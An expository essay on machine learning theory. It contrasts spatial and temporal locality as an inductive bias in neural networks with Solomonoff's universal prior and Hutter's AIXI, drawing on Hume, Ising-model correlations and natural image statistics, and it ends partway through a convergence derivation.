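# Locality in time and space as an inductive bias, compared with universal priors in learning agents

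## What are a locality bias and a universal prior?

Any finite set of observations fits more than one general rule, and usually infinitely many. Suppose a lamp comes on in a room one second after somebody presses a switch on the wall and one week after somebody closes a door in another city. On this evidence alone, either event could be the cause. More evenings of the same kind rule out some rival rules but never all of them. If the distant door also closed seven days before each of those evenings, then "the switch lights the lamp" and "the door lights the lamp a week later" fit the observations equally well, as does "the switch lights the lamp until next Tuesday". The rules disagree only about cases that nobody has seen yet, but everybody still picks the switch.

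An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). A learner needs some bias because without one it would have no grounds for choosing the switch rather than the door, and so no way to predict what the next press will do.

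*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) locates the bias of some learners in a penalty on certain solutions, of others in the wiring of a network, and of Bayesian learners mostly in the prior. A *prior* is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing data. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the prior alone determines which one the learner favors. Say a learner starts with odds of a hundred thousand to one for the switch rule over the door rule. Both rules predicted the lamp with certainty every evening, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by one, and after a thousand evenings the odds are still a hundred thousand to one.

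A good inductive bias mainly reduces the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy (its *sample complexity*). Battaglia and colleagues write that inductive biases often trade flexibility for lower sample complexity, but that a bias that doesn't match the problem can hurt performance by imposing constraints that are too strong.

### Nearness in space and in time

A *locality bias* is an inductive bias towards treating events near each other in space or time as more likely to be related. In its spatial form, each output depends on nearby inputs. For example, to tell whether a point in a photograph lies on the edge of an object, one looks at the pixels around it rather than distant ones. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021), a paper on learning from reward in grid-shaped worlds, expresses this condition for one common type of network layer with a matrix $A_{ab}$ that carries information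 from cell $a$ to cell $b$. The matrix can be nonzero only if $a$ lies inside a small window around $b$.

That is a hard version of the bias, since the learner ignores cells outside the window. A softer version lets influence fade with distance. If the bias turns out to be wrong, a learner with the softer version can still correct it, because evidence can raise the low weight it gave to distant cells. A learner with the hard version cannot, however much evidence it sees, because it cannot represent a hypothesis in which those cells matter.

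In its temporal form, the bias is an assumption that recent events matter more than old ones. Some networks for sequences have it built into their structure. In a recurrent layer, the state at each step depends on the previous state and the current input, so anything older has to pass through every state in between. For agents that learn from reward, the same assumption appears in *credit assignment*, which means deciding which earlier states or actions deserve credit for a later reward. A chess program rewarded only for winning must determine which of its forty moves won the game. The *recency heuristic* is the assumption that the causal link between two events weakens as the time between them grows, and it would give most of the credit to the last few moves.

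Both forms of locality bias need a meaningful measure of distance, such as the distance between pixels in an image or the time between events. If a spreadsheet's columns are in alphabetical order, "hair colour" may sit next to "height", but that is no reason to expect the two to be related.

### Hume on contiguity

The idea is much older than computing. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave nearness, or "contiguity", two separate roles, one of which was to explain how thoughts follow each other. In *Of the Association of Ideas*, a section of his first *Enquiry*, he named three principles that connect ideas: resemblance, contiguity in time or place, and cause or effect. His example of contiguity is a building, where mentioning one apartment naturally leads to questions about the others.

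Locality can also guide judgments about causes themselves. In *Of knowledge and probability*, a part of his earlier *Treatise*, Hume gave eight rules for judging causes and effects. The first is that a cause and its effect must be contiguous in space and time. He wrote that causes that look distant from their effects commonly turn out, on examination, to be linked to them by a chain of contiguous causes, and that when we cannot find the chain, "we still presume it to exist". This presumption is an inductive bias in the modern sense, because people hold it even when they have not observed the chain.

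Hume held that causation consists chiefly in constant union, where one object always accompanies another. An object can be next to another and earlier than it without being its cause. He called contiguity essential only provisionally, "according to the general opinion". He also held that, before any experience, "Any thing may produce any thing." So the *Treatise* contains both a rule that favours causes near their effects and a starting point at which the door in the other city is as good a candidate as the switch.

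### Three networks and one small image

Machine learning systems most commonly build in spatial locality through the wiring of a neural network, which is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights. Counting the connections for one small image shows how strong an assumption the wiring alone can build in.

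Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* uses greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 inputs. A 5 by 5 pixel window that moves one pixel at a time fits in 24 positions across the image and 24 down, so a layer with one unit for each position has 576 units. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Convolutional Networks* compare this layer with a fully connected layer that also has 576 units, so that only the connections differ.

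In a *fully connected network*, every unit is connected to every input. With 576 units and 784 input pixels, that takes 451,584 connections, each with its own weight. In a *locally connected network*, each unit is connected only to a small neighbourhood of the input and has its own weights. If each neighbourhood is 25 pixels, the network has 14,400 connections. A *convolutional network* is a locally connected network that uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. It also has 14,400 connections, but only 25 different weights to learn.

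| Network | Connections | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 451,584 | 451,584 |
| Locally connected | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Convolutional | 14,400 | 25 |

The table leaves out one added constant per unit, which is confusingly also called a bias. Including it gives the convolutional layer 26 adjustable numbers. Locality cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 31, and weight sharing cuts it by a further factor of 576. Practical layers use several sets of shared weights to detect several kinds of feature. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* counts 520 adjustable numbers for a layer with 20 sets, against 23,550 for a fully connected layer of only 30 units, but warns that such counts are not directly comparable because the models differ in essential ways.

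A large enough fully connected network can do anything the smaller networks can. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one by setting the weights of the surplus connections to zero and keeping the remaining ones equal across positions. The two differ in which solution training reaches from a limited number of examples. The fully connected network starts out treating near and far pixels alike. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, it would on average learn the task just as well, whereas a convolutional network's windows would now hold pixels from all over the picture.

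### What locality is not

Convolutional networks combine several assumptions, and it is easy to credit locality with the work of the others.

Weight sharing assumes that a feature worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere, while locality concerns only how large a region of the input each unit draws on. A locally connected network has locality without sharing, and a convolutional network whose window covers the entire image, wrapping round at the border, has sharing without locality. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, use a mathematical model in which they can vary window size and weight sharing independently. On some tasks, only one of the two helps. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) considers strings of bits in which a short run of consecutive bits, at a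 fixed but unknown place, determines the answer. Locally connected networks are "as good as" convolutional ones on this problem, so sharing doesn't help.

The same distinction exists in time. A recurrent layer applies the same rule at every step, which implicitly assumes that the laws do not change over time. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of a physical sequence of events whose outcome should not depend on the time of day. This assumption differs from the assumption that recent events matter more than older ones.

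Smoothness is the assumption that a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. Methods that classify a new case by its most similar known cases rely on something like it. They compare whole examples, such as two photographs that look alike, rather than parts of one example. A rule that answers "yes" when exactly one of two adjacent pixels is black is local but not smooth, because flipping either pixel reverses the answer. The average brightness of a photograph changes smoothly but depends on every pixel.

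Hierarchical composition means computing in stages, each of which works on the results of the stage before. It usually accompanies locality and partly undoes it, because the neighbourhood grows with each stage. The arithmetic in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) shows how quickly it grows. If the input is a row of 1,024 numbers, each unit reads only two neighbouring values, and every layer halves the length of the row, then a unit in the first layer covers 2 inputs, one in the second covers 4, and one in the tenth covers all 1,024. Without the halving, each layer adds only one position, so the network needs 1,023 layers to cover the whole input. A network made entirely of local parts can therefore represent a relation between the first input and the last if it is deep enough, although a single local layer cannot.

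### Programs instead of places

The universal prior comes from the theory of computation and ranks explanations by the length of the computer programs that express them. A program's length depends on the computer it is written for, so all lengths are measured on one universal computer, called the *reference machine*. A computer is universal if, given a suitable program, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can.

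The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on that machine. With $U$ for the machine, $p$ for a program and $\ell(p)$ for its length,

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of one million ones is simple in this sense because a few words describe it. A random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, stresses that changing the reference machine shifts $K$ only by a constant that does not grow with the string, and that no program can compute $K$ in general. Anyone using $K$ therefore has to approximate it, for example with ordinary data compression.

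Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the mathematics of induction, turned program length into a prior in the 1960s. The *universal prior*, $M$, weights every computable explanation by 2 to the minus its program length. The weight of a string $x$ is the sum over all programs whose output begins with $x$ (the star stands for whatever follows):

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

$M(x)$ is the chance that the reference machine's output starts with $x$ if each bit of its program is chosen by tossing a fair coin. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up, and a particular 20-bit program has about a one in a million chance, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. Every computable explanation that fits the data has a weight above zero.

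*Universal induction* is prediction by updating the universal prior on the data seen so far. In effect, it discards every program whose output contradicts the data and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' forecasts. Solomonoff proved that these forecasts rapidly approach the true probabilities if the data come from a computable probability distribution.

The usual score for comparing such a predictor with others is *log loss*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome forecast at one half and 3 bits for one forecast at one eighth. Summed over the data, log loss is a code length, the number of bits it would take to record the data using the predictor's forecasts, so a predictor that scores better also compresses the data better. For universal induction the sum is $-\log_2 M(x)$, which Hutter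 gives as equal to $K(x)$ apart from a term that grows only with the logarithm of the data's length.

Prediction does not yet say what to do. *AIXI* is Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, which plans to maximise reward using a universal prior over environments. It acts in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and this continues until its last cycle, $m$. Its choice is

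$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The expression is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that could be the environment, meaning it would output these observations and rewards given these actions. Each program is weighted by its length, as before. The square bracket is the total reward still to come. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima pick the best action at each future step.

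Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argues that AIXI is the most intelligent "unbiased" agent possible, since it assumes only that a computable distribution generates its environment. AIXI still has an inductive bias, because it prefers generalisations with short programs over others that fit equally well, but this preference is not tied to a particular kind of world.

None of these formulas includes distance in space or time. They weight a program by its length alone, whether it describes a wall switch lighting a lamp or a distant door lighting it a week later. In a convolutional network, by contrast, the connections depend on distance even before training.

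The contrast raises three questions. The first is why favouring nearby things works at all, when nothing in logic requires it. *Grid-to-Graph* gives the short answer that close objects in the physical world are more likely to interact. The second is how the preference differs from universal induction in practice, including how much it reduces the examples and computation needed, and how much it hinders learning when distant things are connected. The third is whether locality is a principle of intelligence in its own right, or knowledge about this world that a general learner could acquire from experience.

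## Why are nearby events related in the physical world?

"Nearby things are related" can mean that physical laws are local or that correlations fade with distance. A law is local if an event directly affects only its immediate surroundings, and affects anything further away only through what lies between. Correlations fade with distance if measurements made close together resemble each other more than measurements made far apart. Physicists have strong evidence for local laws, but a learner sees only measurements, so a locality bias helps only if local laws produce detectable patterns in those measurements.

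No influence travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. Sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth, so if the Sun went dark, nothing on Earth could react to the change for eight minutes. Logic doesn't require such a limit. In Newton's theory of gravity, a moving planet changes its pull on every other body at once, however far away. In Einstein's theory, which superseded it, changes in gravity travel at the speed of light.

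Most everyday influences are also short-range. Heat, for instance, passes through a metal bar from each atom to the atoms around it. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) counts locality among the deepest principles of physics and defines it to mean that "things directly affect only what is in their immediate vicinity". When physicists simulate such a system on a grid, they let each cell interact only with its neighbours.

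Correlations fade with distance when the steps in between are unreliable. Local laws alone are not enough to make them fade. In a row of dominoes, each one can knock over only the next, yet the fall of the first makes the last one fall too, however long the row.

### A row of spins

The *Ising model*, a standard simplified magnet, shows what unreliable steps do. In its one-dimensional version, spins stand in a row and each points up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). Two adjacent spins have energy $-J$ if they agree and $+J$ if they disagree, and no other spins interact. Heat jostles them at random. At temperature $T$, an arrangement $s$ of the whole row has probability

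$$P(s)\propto \exp\Big(K\sum_i s_i s_{i+1}\Big),\qquad K=\frac{J}{kT},$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A large $K$ means strong coupling or little heat.

The correlation between two spins is the average of their product. For adjacent spins, agreement has weight $e^{K}$ and disagreement $e^{-K}$, so the average is

$$\frac{e^{K}-e^{-K}}{e^{K}+e^{-K}}=\tanh K.$$

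The product of two spins further apart equals the products of all the adjacent pairs between them multiplied together, because each spin in the middle appears twice and its square is 1. In a row with free ends, each adjacent pair agrees or disagrees independently of the others, so the average of the whole product is the product of the pairs' averages. The correlation at distance $r$ is therefore $\tanh^r K$.

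| Distance | Correlation at $K=1$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.004 |

At $K=1$, adjacent spins agree 88 per cent of the time, but spins ten places apart agree only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. *Guiding Principle for Minor-Embedding in Simulated-Annealing-Based Ising Machines* (2020) derives the same result for a closed ring, with a correction that is negligible for long rings.

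This decay is exponential, since every further step multiplies the correlation by the same factor. The *correlation length*, the distance over which the correlation falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), is 3.7 places at $K=1$. Cooling the row to $K=2$ raises the correlation at distance 10 from 0.07 to 0.69, but the decay is still exponential. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that correlations in one-dimensional models decay exponentially at every temperature above zero.

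### Two neighbours are enough

Suppose a learner has to predict one spin in the row and can look at all the others. Only two terms in the formula for $P(s)$ contain spin $s_i$, one for each of its neighbours. Everything else cancels when one computes the probability of $s_i$ given the rest:

$$P(s_i=+1\mid \text{all others})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2K(s_{i-1}+s_{i+1})}}.$$

With $K=1$ and both neighbours up, $s_i$ is up with probability 0.98. If the neighbours disagree, the probability is 0.5. The spin ten places away doesn't change either probability, because it is correlated with $s_i$ only through a neighbour that the learner already sees.

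So a model can be local even when distant parts of the data correlate, but only if the distant parts add no information once the model has the near ones. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this added information with *conditional mutual information*, the number of bits that a distant region adds about a cell once the region around that cell is known. It is zero in the row of spins. It is also zero for three bits that are always equal, even though the outer two correlate perfectly, because the middle bit already determines them both.

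Local rules can also produce data in which neighboring cells are uncorrelated. Hu and colleagues start from a row of zeros and, for each adjacent pair, flip both cells together with probability one half. Each flip changes the number of ones by two or leaves it alone, so the total stays even, and in the end every row with an even number of ones is equally likely. In a row of three or more cells, any two are then uncorrelated, even if they are adjacent. A learner can work out a missing cell if it sees all the others, because the total must be even, but if even one more is missing it can only guess. A local model of these data therefore predicts no better than chance.

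### How many numbers does a local world need?

Lin and colleagues use local interactions to explain why neural networks of practical size work. Their example is telling cats from dogs in greyscale photographs with a million pixels, each of which can take 256 values. There are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible photographs, and an arbitrary classification rule would need a separate probability for each one. Yet networks with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers classify the photographs quite well.

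Their argument starts from the probability of the data $x$ given a category, such as the probability of a particular image given that it shows a cat. They take minus the natural logarithm of this probability and call it the Hamiltonian, $H$, because in physics it corresponds to energy. For $n$ binary variables, it is always possible to write

$$H(x)=h+\sum_i h_i x_i+\sum_{i<j}h_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_{i<j<k}h_{ijk}x_ix_jx_k+\cdots$$

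with one coefficient for every possible set of variables. That makes $2^n$ coefficients, and an arbitrary function needs all of them. At $n=260$ there are already more coefficients than atoms in the observable universe, which Lin and colleagues put at about $10^{78}$.

Hamiltonians in physics are much simpler. Their terms typically multiply only two to four variables, and if interactions are local, these variables are neighbours. For binary variables in a row, the count falls as follows.

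| Assumption | Coefficients | $n=20$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ |
| At most two variables in a term | $1+n+n(n-1)/2$ | 211 | 5,051 |
| Also, only neighbours interact | $2n$ | 40 | 200 |
| Also, the same coefficients everywhere | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Locality alone is enough to turn exponential growth in the number of terms into linear growth, because it limits how many variables a term can have. If a term can combine only variables within five consecutive positions, there are at most 16 terms per position, or about 1,600 for $n=100$, even with no other limit on the terms. Locality removes far fewer terms when each term is already limited to two variables, cutting the number from 5,051 to 200.

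Lin and colleagues give a similar count for sound, where the variables are $n$ successive air pressures at a microphone. Terms of at most two variables need $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ coefficients, which is 501,501 for a thousand readings. They say that linking only neighbouring readings reduces this to $2n$, or 2,000. (Counting every remaining term gives $3n$, which doesn't affect the argument.) If the same law holds at every moment, three coefficients are enough.

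To classify an image, a network needs the probability of each category given the image. Bayes' rule lets it calculate this from the probability of the image given each category. Lin and colleagues show that a network that can compute the Hamiltonians needs only one standard extra layer to do this, so classification takes little computation if computing the Hamiltonians does.

The argument depends on observing the right variables. Lin and colleagues warn that discarding some of a simple system's variables, or observing only mixtures of them, generally leaves data with a complicated distribution. The row of spins is an exception. *An exact alternative solution method of 1D Ising model with Block-spin transformation* (2018) removes a spin by summing over its two values, which leaves a term containing only its two neighbours. Hiding every second spin therefore leaves a row in which still only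 neighbours interact, with $K$ reduced from 1 to 0.66. On a square grid, however, each hidden spin has four neighbours, and summing over it links all four directly, including pairs that were never adjacent. Photographs leave out most of the scene that produced them, so local laws in the scene do not guarantee a local Hamiltonian for the pixels.

### How fast do correlations fade in photographs?

They fade much more slowly than in the row of spins. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe a well-known measurement from the 1990s, for which Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey state park. They computed the *power spectrum* of the pictures, which gives the amount of contrast at each spatial frequency $k$. Broad patches of light and shade have low frequencies and fine detail has high ones.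 The spectrum followed

$$S(k)=\frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}},\qquad \eta=0.19,$$

where $A$ is a constant. A spectrum of this form corresponds to a correlation between pixels that falls as distance to the power $-\eta$.

With $\eta=0.19$, the correlation between pixels falls to 65 per cent of its value when the distance between them grows tenfold, and to 42 per cent when it grows a hundredfold. In the row of spins at $K=1$, the correlation at distance 10 is only 9 per cent of the correlation at distance 1, and at distance 100 it is practically zero.

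Other collections of images give similar exponents. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports a spectrum that falls as $k^{-2.0\pm0.1}$ in patches of a photograph from the Okavango Delta in Botswana. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) finds an exponent of about $-2$ in 12,000 patches from another collection, over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. An exponent of exactly 2 would mean $\eta=0$, where the decline would be logarithmic, which is even slower than a power law. When Ruderman reduced every pixel to pure black or white, $\eta$ changed only from 0.19 to 0.20.

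A power law has no correlation length. The row of spins at $K=1$ has a correlation length of 3.7 places, so a much wider window would be a waste. Photographs have no such length, because their statistics look the same at every magnification. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) tested this on black-and-white versions of woodland pictures by merging blocks of pixels into single pixels. The frequencies of all possible 3 by 3 patterns stayed the same. So nearby pixels in natural images are more strongly related than distant ones, but no neighbourhood size stands out.

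The correlation between pixels decays slowly with distance because scenes contain objects. Two points on the same tree trunk look alike because they are made of the same material and receive similar light, and neither has to influence the other while the camera takes the picture. Ruderman modelled a scene as a pile of randomly placed, overlapping shapes, each a random shade of grey. In this model, the correlation between two pixels is proportional to the probability that they lie on the same shape. If the shapes come in all sizes and their diameters follow a power law, the correlation also follows a power law in the distance between the pixels.

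*Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese, 2012) extended the calculation to transparent shapes. For overlapping circles whose diameters $s$ had probabilities proportional to $s^{-3.2}$, correlation fell as distance to the power $-0.2$, close to Ruderman's measured value. Transparency only multiplied the correlation by a constant. When all the circles had the same diameter, the correlation was zero beyond that diameter. Correlations in photographs therefore extend over long distances because the world contains both large and small objects, seen from near and far. Local forces help explain why objects exist, since they hold a trunk or a rock together, but the exponent depends on the mix of apparent sizes.

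### Do local laws explain how networks recognise objects?

The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward think Lin and colleagues explain too little. They write that symmetry and locality are facts about the dynamics of the world, but that it is not clear that trained networks compute the simple functions found in physics. Even if the networks did, someone would still have to explain how those functions relate to recognising a dog from its pixels. For Batterman and Woodward, the main question is how networks find functions that work at the scale of dogs and cats.

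Lin and colleagues have a partial answer. They describe images as produced by a series of steps, in which the choice of "cat" determines a body shape, a colouring and a posture, and these determine the pixels. They prove that the best possible inference can undo such a series one step at a time, and argue that a deep network could plausibly carry out each step with few resources. This connects pixels to objects, but it shows only that a suitable network exists. They say that their paper is about what a network can represent and the resources this takes, not how quickly it can learn. Batterman and Woodward are right that this leaves open how training finds the network.

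Batterman and Woodward's own explanation is that networks pick up statistical regularities in the data, especially correlations among three or more pixels. They cite Noam Levi and Yaron Oz, who found that the correlations in several standard image collections follow a common power law, quite unlike uncorrelated random data. Batterman and Woodward take this contrast as a sign that classification needs more than pairwise correlations. This doesn't follow, because Levi and Oz also built artificial data that have the same power law but, by construction, contain only averages and pairwise correlations. Similarly, when the circles in the pictures by Zylberberg and colleagues are highly transparent, the picture starts to resemble formless noise, although its pairwise correlations have the same shape as those of a picture of crisp discs. Pairwise correlations that fade with distance are therefore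 not enough to show that an image contains objects.

Batterman and Woodward have better evidence in a small test on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. With the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch, they mapped how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart are both white in images of each digit, and then did the same for three pixels. The three-pixel maps distinguish the digits clearly better. In the maps they show, the third pixel is about nine pixels from the first, roughly a third of the width of the image. The test shows that the images contain this information, but not that networks use it. As evidence that networks do, they cite experiments by Maria Refinetti and colleagues, whose networks relied on averages and pairwise correlations early in training and on more complex statistics later. They call these results somewhat preliminary.

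An experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to a direct test of how much a model can do with local information. They used diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps, so the share of noise falls from 1 to 0. The network that removes the noise normally takes the whole image as input at every step. Hu and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST that take only a 7 by 7 window around each pixel, and used them for different parts of the process.

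| Network with the whole image | Network with a 7 by 7 window | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | Never | Recognisable digits |
| Never | At every step | No recognisable digits |
| Noise share 0.2 to 0.5 | All other steps | As good as using the whole image throughout |
| All other steps | Noise share 0.2 to 0.5 | Many digits hard to recognise |

Local information was thus enough for most of the process, but not for the middle. When the image is nearly clean, a pixel's neighbours almost determine it, and when the image is nearly all noise, distant pixels add little. In between, the neighbours are too noisy to determine the pixel, and distant strokes still help. The estimated conditional mutual information peaked at a noise share of about 0.3 to 0.4 for both the digits and a similar collection of clothing images. However, the comparison in the table covers only small pictures of digits,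 which the researchers judged by eye.

Both sides are partly right. Local structure makes much of the work easy, as Lin and colleagues would expect, but producing a whole digit requires relations that no small window contains, as Batterman and Woodward would expect. The two explanations also depend on each other. The statistics of images come from objects, and objects exist because of physics, but physics alone does not explain what a network will learn from a finite set of pictures.

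Batterman and Woodward add that on tables of data, which lack the strong local correlations of images, deep networks do worse than methods based on decision trees. This supports their view that the structure of the data matters. But tables also lack the smooth variation and symmetries of images, as Batterman and Woodward note, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of locality.

### Where nearness misleads

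Spins in a magnet can be correlated over any distance even if they interact only locally. On a square grid, many paths connect two distant spins, and the number of paths grows with distance. At the *critical point*, this growth balances the weakening of correlation along each path. *Tensor Networks* (2020) defines the critical point as the temperature at which the correlation length becomes infinite. A single row of spins has no such temperature above absolute zero. At the grid's critical point, correlation falls only as distance to the power $-1/4$, nearly as slowly as in photographs. Below that temperature, most of the spins line up, and the correlation between distant spins never fades to zero.

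Distant spins in the critical grid are far from independent, but a local model would still do well. Hu and colleagues point out that the conditional mutual information between a spin and distant spins is exactly zero, given the surrounding region that separates them. A learner that sees a spin's four neighbours can therefore ignore the rest of the grid. If it sees only a few scattered spins, it has to take account of distant ones.

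Memory can relate events that are far apart in time, much as the critical grid relates points that are far apart in space. The virus that causes chickenpox can lie dormant in nerve cells for decades before it causes shingles. The virus is physically present throughout, so the first infection does not act directly across the gap in time. Lin and colleagues note that one can always describe a process so that its next step depends only on its present state, as long as that state includes everything about the past that still matters. A doctor who could see every nerve cell would not need the patient's history. In practice the infection is hidden, so a childhood illness predicts shingles better than most of what happened last week.

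Communication links make distance on a map the wrong measure of how closely events are related. London and New York are about 5,600 kilometres apart, and a signal in optical fibre covers that distance in about 28 milliseconds. A price on a trader's screen in London may depend more on an exchange in New York than on anything in the street outside. The laws of physics are still local, because the signal passes through every metre of the cable, but a learner that measures distance in kilometres will look for causes in the wrong place. Even the door in another city could light the lamp a week later if somebody had connected the two through the internet and a timer.

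Quantum mechanics allows correlations that don't depend on distance. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measurements of their spins along the same direction always give opposite results, whether the detectors are one metre or a thousand kilometres apart. Two gloves from one pair, posted to different cities, are correlated in the same way because each glove was left or right from the start. But the physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that properties each particle had from the start can't account for everything quantum mechanics predicts for measurements along different directions, provided that the choice of directions is independent of how the particles were prepared. Experiments have since confirmed the quantum predictions. Nobody can use these correlations to send a message, though, because each detector on its own records up and down equally often, whatever happens at the other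 one. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the two records, which requires an ordinary signal travelling no faster than light.

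## What does universal induction assume and guarantee?

Unlike a learner that looks for causes nearby, universal induction does not rely on facts about this world, yet mathematicians can prove how well it predicts. The proofs follow from how its prior is constructed, which a very small machine can illustrate.

### Random programs and weighted predictors

Imagine a machine that reads a program bit by bit and prints bits. A fair coin flip determines each bit of the program, and the machine accepts only three kinds of program.

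| Program | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000… | 1/2 |
| 10 | 010101… | 1/4 |
| 11, then any further bits | a copy of the further bits | 1/4 |

The output starts with 0000 if the coin flips start with 0, which has probability 1/2, or with 11 followed by 0000, which has probability 1/64. This machine's version of $M(0000)$ is therefore 33/64. In the same way, 0101 gets 17/64. The string 0110 gets only 1/64, because only the copying program can print it.

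The probability of the next bit is one of these numbers divided by another. After 000, the probability of another 0 is $M(0000)/M(000)$ = 33/34, or about 0.97. After 010, the probability of a 1 is 17/18. After 011, only the copying program is left, so 0 and 1 each have probability one half.

We can get the same numbers by treating each row of the table as a predictor that assigns a probability to every string, then averaging the predictors. The first row gives probability 1 to a string of zeros, and the second gives probability 1 to an alternating string. The third gives equal probability to all strings of the same length, because it copies coin tosses. With weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the average probability of 0000 is $\frac12\cdot 1+\frac14\cdot 0+\frac14\cdot\frac1{16}$, which is again 33/64. The third row also shows how a prior made of deterministic programs can model noisy data.

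A universal machine has programs for every computable rule instead of three. Hutter writes its prior as a mixture,

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where $\nu$ runs over a list that includes every computable probability distribution, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$'s place in the list. The weights add up to at most one because no complete program is the beginning of another, just as none of 0, 10 and 11 begins another. The coin-tossing sum and the mixture can differ by a constant factor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the corresponding constructions for agents equivalent but not necessarily equal. Some programs also run forever without printing another bit, so $M$'s probabilities for the next bit can add up to slightly less than one, which Hutter considers acceptable and correctable.

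Some simpler priors can never confirm a universal rule, a problem that $M$ avoids by keeping every computable rule. A learner that spreads its initial belief evenly over all possible fractions of black ravens, from 0 to 1, gives any single fraction probability zero, including 1. Hutter points out that "all ravens are black" therefore keeps probability zero however many black ravens the learner sees. In $M$, "always black" is a short program with a positive weight, so evidence can raise that weight.

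### Dominance

No term in the mixture is negative, so dropping all but one of them cannot make the sum larger. For every computable $\nu$,

$$M(x)\ \ge\ c\,2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

The constant $c$ allows for the difference between the two constructions and depends on neither $x$ nor $\nu$. This property is *dominance*. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 M(x)\ \le\ -\log_2\nu(x)+K(\nu)+\log_2(1/c).$$

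The left side is $M$'s total log loss, and the first term on the right is $\nu$'s. So $M$'s total loss exceeds $\nu$'s by at most $K(\nu)$ bits plus a constant, however long the data is. On the small machine, the alternating predictor has weight 1/4, so the mixture loses at most 2 bits in total on 010101….

If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, a predictor with the right probability loses about 0.469 bits per toss, or 469,000 bits over a million tosses. If the predictor's program is 100 bits long, $M$ loses at most about 469,100 bits plus the constant.

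Dominance requires no assumption about where the data come from. It holds for every string and every computable predictor, including one built on the assumption that nearby events are related. But it only guarantees $M$'s performance relative to those predictors, so if they all predict some data badly, $M$ may too.

### How fast do the predictions become accurate?

To show that $M$'s forecasts approach the true probabilities, one has to assume that a computable distribution generated the data. The proof is shortest for a sequence without any randomness, such as the binary digits of $\pi$. Let $a_t$ be the probability that $M$ gives to the correct bit at step $t$. Any probability $a$ satisfies $(1-a)^2\le-\frac12\ln a$, so

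$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-a_t)^2\ \le\ -\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ln a_t\ \le\ \frac12\ln 2\cdot K(x_{1:\infty}).$$

The middle expression is half of $M$'s total log loss, measured with natural logarithms. The last step holds because $M$ gives the sequence a probability of at least 2 to the power of minus the sequence's complexity. Infinitely many squares can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero, so $M$ eventually predicts each digit with near certainty.

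For binary data from a computable distribution $\mu$, Hutter gives Solomonoff's general result as follows, here with $M$ in place of his symbol $\xi$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{x_{<t}}\mu(x_{<t})\Big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\Big)^2\ \stackrel{+}{\le}\ \frac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu).$$

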